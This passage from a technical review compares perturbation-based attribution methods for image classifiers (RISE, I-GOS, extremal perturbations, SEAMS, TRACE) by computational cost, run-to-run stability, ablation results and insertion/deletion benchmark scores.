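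Qi and colleagues suggest that random masks hurt RISE's deletion score by leaving highlights in irrelevant background, but they didn't test this by adding masks. In Sakowicz's experiments, RISE's insertion and pointing results improved little after the first 1,000 masks. More masks alone would probably not lower the deletion score from 0.12 to 0.04, and the coarse cells are a more likely cause of the gap.

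### What one optimised mask costs

Each gradient takes a forward pass and a backward pass, which traces the effect of the mask back through the network. The network's weights stay fixed, so the backward pass takes roughly as much arithmetic as the forward one. Counting each pair as two forward passes gives these costs per map:

| Method | Passes | Equivalent forward passes |
|---|---|---|
| RISE, 8,000 masks | 8,000 forward | 8,000 |
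| Meaningful perturbation, 500 steps | 500 pairs | 1,000 |
| Extremal perturbations, one area | 1,600 pairs | 3,200 |
| Extremal perturbations, four areas | 6,400 pairs | 12,800 |
| Extremal perturbations, six areas | 9,600 pairs | 19,200 |
| I-GOS, 13 steps of 20 gradients | 260 pairs | 520, plus trials of the step size |

Fong and colleagues learn the mask for each area independently, with 1,600 steps per mask. Processing all six masks as one batch can save time, but the network still has to run forward and backward passes on 9,600 masked images. A full set of extremal perturbations therefore takes more computation than a standard RISE map, while I-GOS takes much less because it needs only 13 steps on average.

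Qi and colleagues timed three of the methods with ResNet50 on an Nvidia 1080 Ti. At 224 × 224, I-GOS took 6.07 seconds per image, meaningful perturbation 17.03 and RISE 61.77. The real gap between I-GOS and RISE is probably less than tenfold, because Fel and colleagues measured 13.2 seconds for RISE with the same number of masks on a P100, a GPU with similar arithmetic speed. By that measurement, I-GOS would be only about twice as fast.

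Optimised masks have another speed advantage at high resolution. I-GOS took 5.62 seconds at 7 × 7, so moving to 224 × 224 added less than half a second. RISE needs many more masks on a finer grid.

RISE gains more from extra hardware because its masks can run in parallel, while each step of a search depends on the previous one. Someone who needs maps for thousands of images can still spread the images over several GPUs with either method.

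### Errors that a second run may not reveal

Like hierarchical perturbation, a search that always starts from the same mask and involves no randomness repeats its errors in every run, so rerunning it would not expose them. For example, Qi and colleagues show a meaningful-perturbation map for "yawl", a type of sailing boat, that highlights a person instead of the boat, and another for "impala" that highlights the grass. They attribute both errors to local optima.

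The penalty weights can also change the result. Qi and colleagues raised both weights a hundredfold at 28 × 28 with VGG19. The deletion score rose from 0.106 to 0.134 for meaningful perturbation and from 0.083 to 0.090 for I-GOS. The insertion score fell from 0.534 to 0.521 for meaningful perturbation but rose from 0.542 to 0.570 for I-GOS. The best weights for one search method were therefore not the best for the other.

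Qi and colleagues found that optimisation-based methods also usually work badly when the model's confidence is below 0.01 or its prediction is wrong. In one failed example, the insertion curve stayed flat until almost the whole image had been restored. Some labels in the pointing game also had very low scores, which hurt both optimised methods but apparently not RISE.

One simple explanation is that the penalties are fixed. In the four-cell photograph with λ₁ = 0.3, hiding the dog's head lowers the objective from 1.0 to 0.6. If every score were a hundredth as large, hiding the head would raise the objective from 0.01 to 0.303, and the best mask would hide nothing. RISE's values and their sampling noise would all shrink by the same factor, so the order of the cells would not change. Adjusting the penalties to the model's confidence might therefore help the search.

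### Masks that fool the model

A search can also lower the score without covering the evidence. Image classifiers are sensitive to some finely tuned patterns of small changes, called adversarial patterns, and a high-resolution mask has enough adjustable values to create one. Such a mask does well on the deletion test because the score falls, but it does poorly on the insertion test because the pixels it picked out don't help the model recognise the object.

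I-GOS uses a blurred baseline, the smoothness penalty and random noise to prevent this. Qi and colleagues removed the last two in turn, and also tried a fixed step size (deletion / insertion, with VGG19):

| Version of I-GOS | 224 × 224 | 28 × 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.034 / 0.525 | 0.090 / 0.570 |
| Without the smoothness penalty | 0.031 / 0.371 | 0.084 / 0.518 |
| Without added noise | 0.056 / 0.419 | 0.087 / 0.563 |
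| With a fixed step size | 0.039 / 0.502 | 0.091 / 0.540 |

Removing the smoothness penalty slightly improved the deletion score at both resolutions. It also lowered the insertion score, by 0.153 at 224 × 224 and by 0.052 at 28 × 28, so a better deletion score can accompany a worse explanation.

Removing the added noise lowered the insertion score by 0.105 at a resolution of 224 × 224 but by only 0.007 at 28 × 28. In a photograph of a daddy longlegs, the mask made with noise covered the legs entirely. Qi and colleagues suspect that the mask made without noise only put a break in the image of each leg, which may have been enough to lower the model's confidence.

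RISE draws its masks without using the model's scores, so it doesn't search for patterns that fool the model. Its mask cells are also too large to form most such patterns. Unusual half-hidden images can still distort its target map, as described earlier.

### SEAMS and the return of random variation

In *What Pixels Are Enough?*, Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026) optimise a soft mask, whose values can lie between 0 and 1. Their method, SEAMS, looks for a small set of pixels that keeps the model's output close to its original value. It fills the hidden parts with a mixture of a blurred copy of the image and a heavily distorted one. In the standard version, the search takes 2,000 steps and creates four new distorted copies at each step. It also randomly crops, rotates and recolours the combined image before the model sees it.

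The random changes make the search noisy. Trędowicz and colleagues ran it with five random seeds on each image. For masks that preserve a class probability, the average correlation between runs was 0.84 for both a vision transformer and a convolutional network. On the transformer, the average overlap between two thresholded masks, measured as the shared area divided by the combined area, was 0.617. Two masks of equal size with that overlap share about 76% of their pixels, so roughly a quarter of each mask changes from run to run.

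Trędowicz and colleagues describe the masks as stable across random initialisations. But their published procedure starts every mask from the same values, so the differences between runs probably come from the random distortions. The result doesn't show whether masks would be stable from different starting values. For comparison, masks from a trained network and a fully randomised copy of it had a correlation of 0.28. Their main benchmark uses the pixel-by-pixel median of three masks, which should reduce the variation between runs much as averaging does in RISE.

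Some variation can also come from images that have several good masks. In a photograph of many strawberries, SEAMS tends to keep only one or a few, because these are enough to preserve the output. In the four-goldfish example, any one fish preserves the full score of 0.9, so there are four equally good masks. RISE gives all four fish the same target value, so a user who wants to know which objects contribute to the prediction may prefer it to SEAMS, which has the narrower aim of finding a few pixels that are enough.

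### When the test resembles the objective

Trędowicz and colleagues compare SEAMS with extremal perturbations and iGOS++ but not with RISE. The three searches had similar budgets. SEAMS and extremal perturbations each used 6,000 forward-and-backward passes per image, and iGOS++ about 5,500. They took 49.4, 40.4 and 21.7 seconds, respectively. Results for a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, were:

| Test | SEAMS | iGOS++ | Extremal perturbations |
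|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the least important pixels first (higher is better) | 68.1 | 59.3 | 55.7 |
| Keep only the top 10% of pixels (higher is better) | 74.2 | 42.8 | 23.7 |
| Remove the most important pixels first (lower is better) | 39.7 | 27.4 | 44.4 |

SEAMS searches for pixels that are enough to preserve the output, and it does best on both tests that keep the important pixels. It does worse than iGOS++ on the test that removes them, which is closer to one of the objectives of iGOS++. Such tests can also favour optimised masks over RISE, which optimises neither the output after keeping pixels nor the output after removing them.

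A longer search doesn't necessarily improve the test result. When the test kept the top 10% of pixels, SEAMS scored 79.6 on 100 photographs after 50 steps and 73.1 after 500. Trędowicz and colleagues explain that longer searches produce sparser masks, which rank fewer pixels.

The experiments also include a random control, which keeps a random 10% of the pixels and, unlike RISE, does not use the model's scores. On a smaller transformer, the control preserved a class probability of 51.6%, compared with 58.8% for SEAMS and 28.3% for plain integrated gradients. The test fills in missing pixels by interpolating from their neighbours, so evenly scattered pixels let it reconstruct much of the image. A smooth RISE map would keep a few compact patches instead, so it would probably do badly in this test even if it correctly identified the object.

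SEAMS kept part of its advantage on a model that was not used in the search. Masks made for the transformer preserved 53.6% of the class probability on a convolutional network, compared with 43.9% for the random control. This makes it less likely that the masks only exploit quirks of one model.

The class probabilities depend on what fills the hidden parts of the image. In a separate set of ten photographs, the average probability was 0.934 with a blurred background similar to the one used in the search, and 0.682 with a grey one. For a photograph of a coucal, a type of bird, the probability fell from 1.00 to 0.26.

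### Searching without gradients

In principle, someone who can only see a model's scores could estimate each gradient by changing the mask values one at a time. For I-GOS with 260 gradients, this would take about 13,000 forward passes with a 7 × 7 mask, 204,000 with a 28 × 28 mask and 13 million with a 224 × 224 mask. Only the 7 × 7 version would need roughly as many passes as RISE.

*A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents TRACE, a search method that doesn't use gradients. TRACE divides the image into about 64 irregular regions and searches for a small set that gives a high score. The search runs in five rounds. For classification, TRACE draws 32 random masks in each round, each showing exactly eight regions. It then makes the regions in the seven best masks more likely to appear in the next round. After at most 160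 forward passes, it returns the best mask.

Like RISE, TRACE uses random masks and needs only scores, but it keeps the best mask instead of an average. It therefore risks missing a good mask. If 0.5% of all possible masks are nearly as good as the best one, 160 purely random draws have a 55% chance of including at least one. Gu and colleagues estimate that adapting the draws raises this chance to about 88%, assuming the odds of a good mask grow by half each round. A user can't tell from the result whether the search missed a better mask.

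TRACE can also provide the starting point for a greedy search, which adds the region that helps most at each step until it has ranked them all. For photographs that the vision-language model CLIP classified correctly, starting from TRACE raised the average insertion score from 0.843 to 0.868 and reduced the total number of forward passes.

Other starting points made the result worse. On 100 photographs, the greedy search scored 0.839 on its own, 0.825 to 0.827 from three random sets of regions, and 0.812 to 0.821 from three sets derived from a gradient-optimised soft mask. The starting sets differed in size as well as origin, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the gradients, but it does show that optimising a soft mask first doesn't guarantee a good start.

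Gu and colleagues include RISE and HSIC attribution among their baselines for CLIP and report that methods that search over regions scored much higher than those that do not. The greedy search used about 4,100 forward passes, roughly half as many as a standard RISE map made from 8,000 masks. But it chooses each region by how adding or removing regions changes the score, which is close to what the insertion test measures. A RISE map estimates an average effect over many random masks, so part of the gap comes from the choice of test.

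Gradient-based optimisation did poorly in tests on larger models that answer questions about photographs. With Qwen2.5-VL-3B, on yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present, iGOS++ had an insertion score of 0.775 and a deletion score of 0.754. If both tests use the same baseline, ranking the regions at random gives equal scores on average, so the iGOS++ maps were only slightly better than random. The greedy search scored 0.931 for insertion and 0.371 for deletion.

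The backward passes also need more memory, because the program must store the network's intermediate results. With the larger LLaVA-v1.5-7B, iGOS++ used 93.9 gigabytes at its peak, or 18.9 with memory-saving settings, while TRACE used 13.4. RISE should also avoid this extra memory use when run in small batches.
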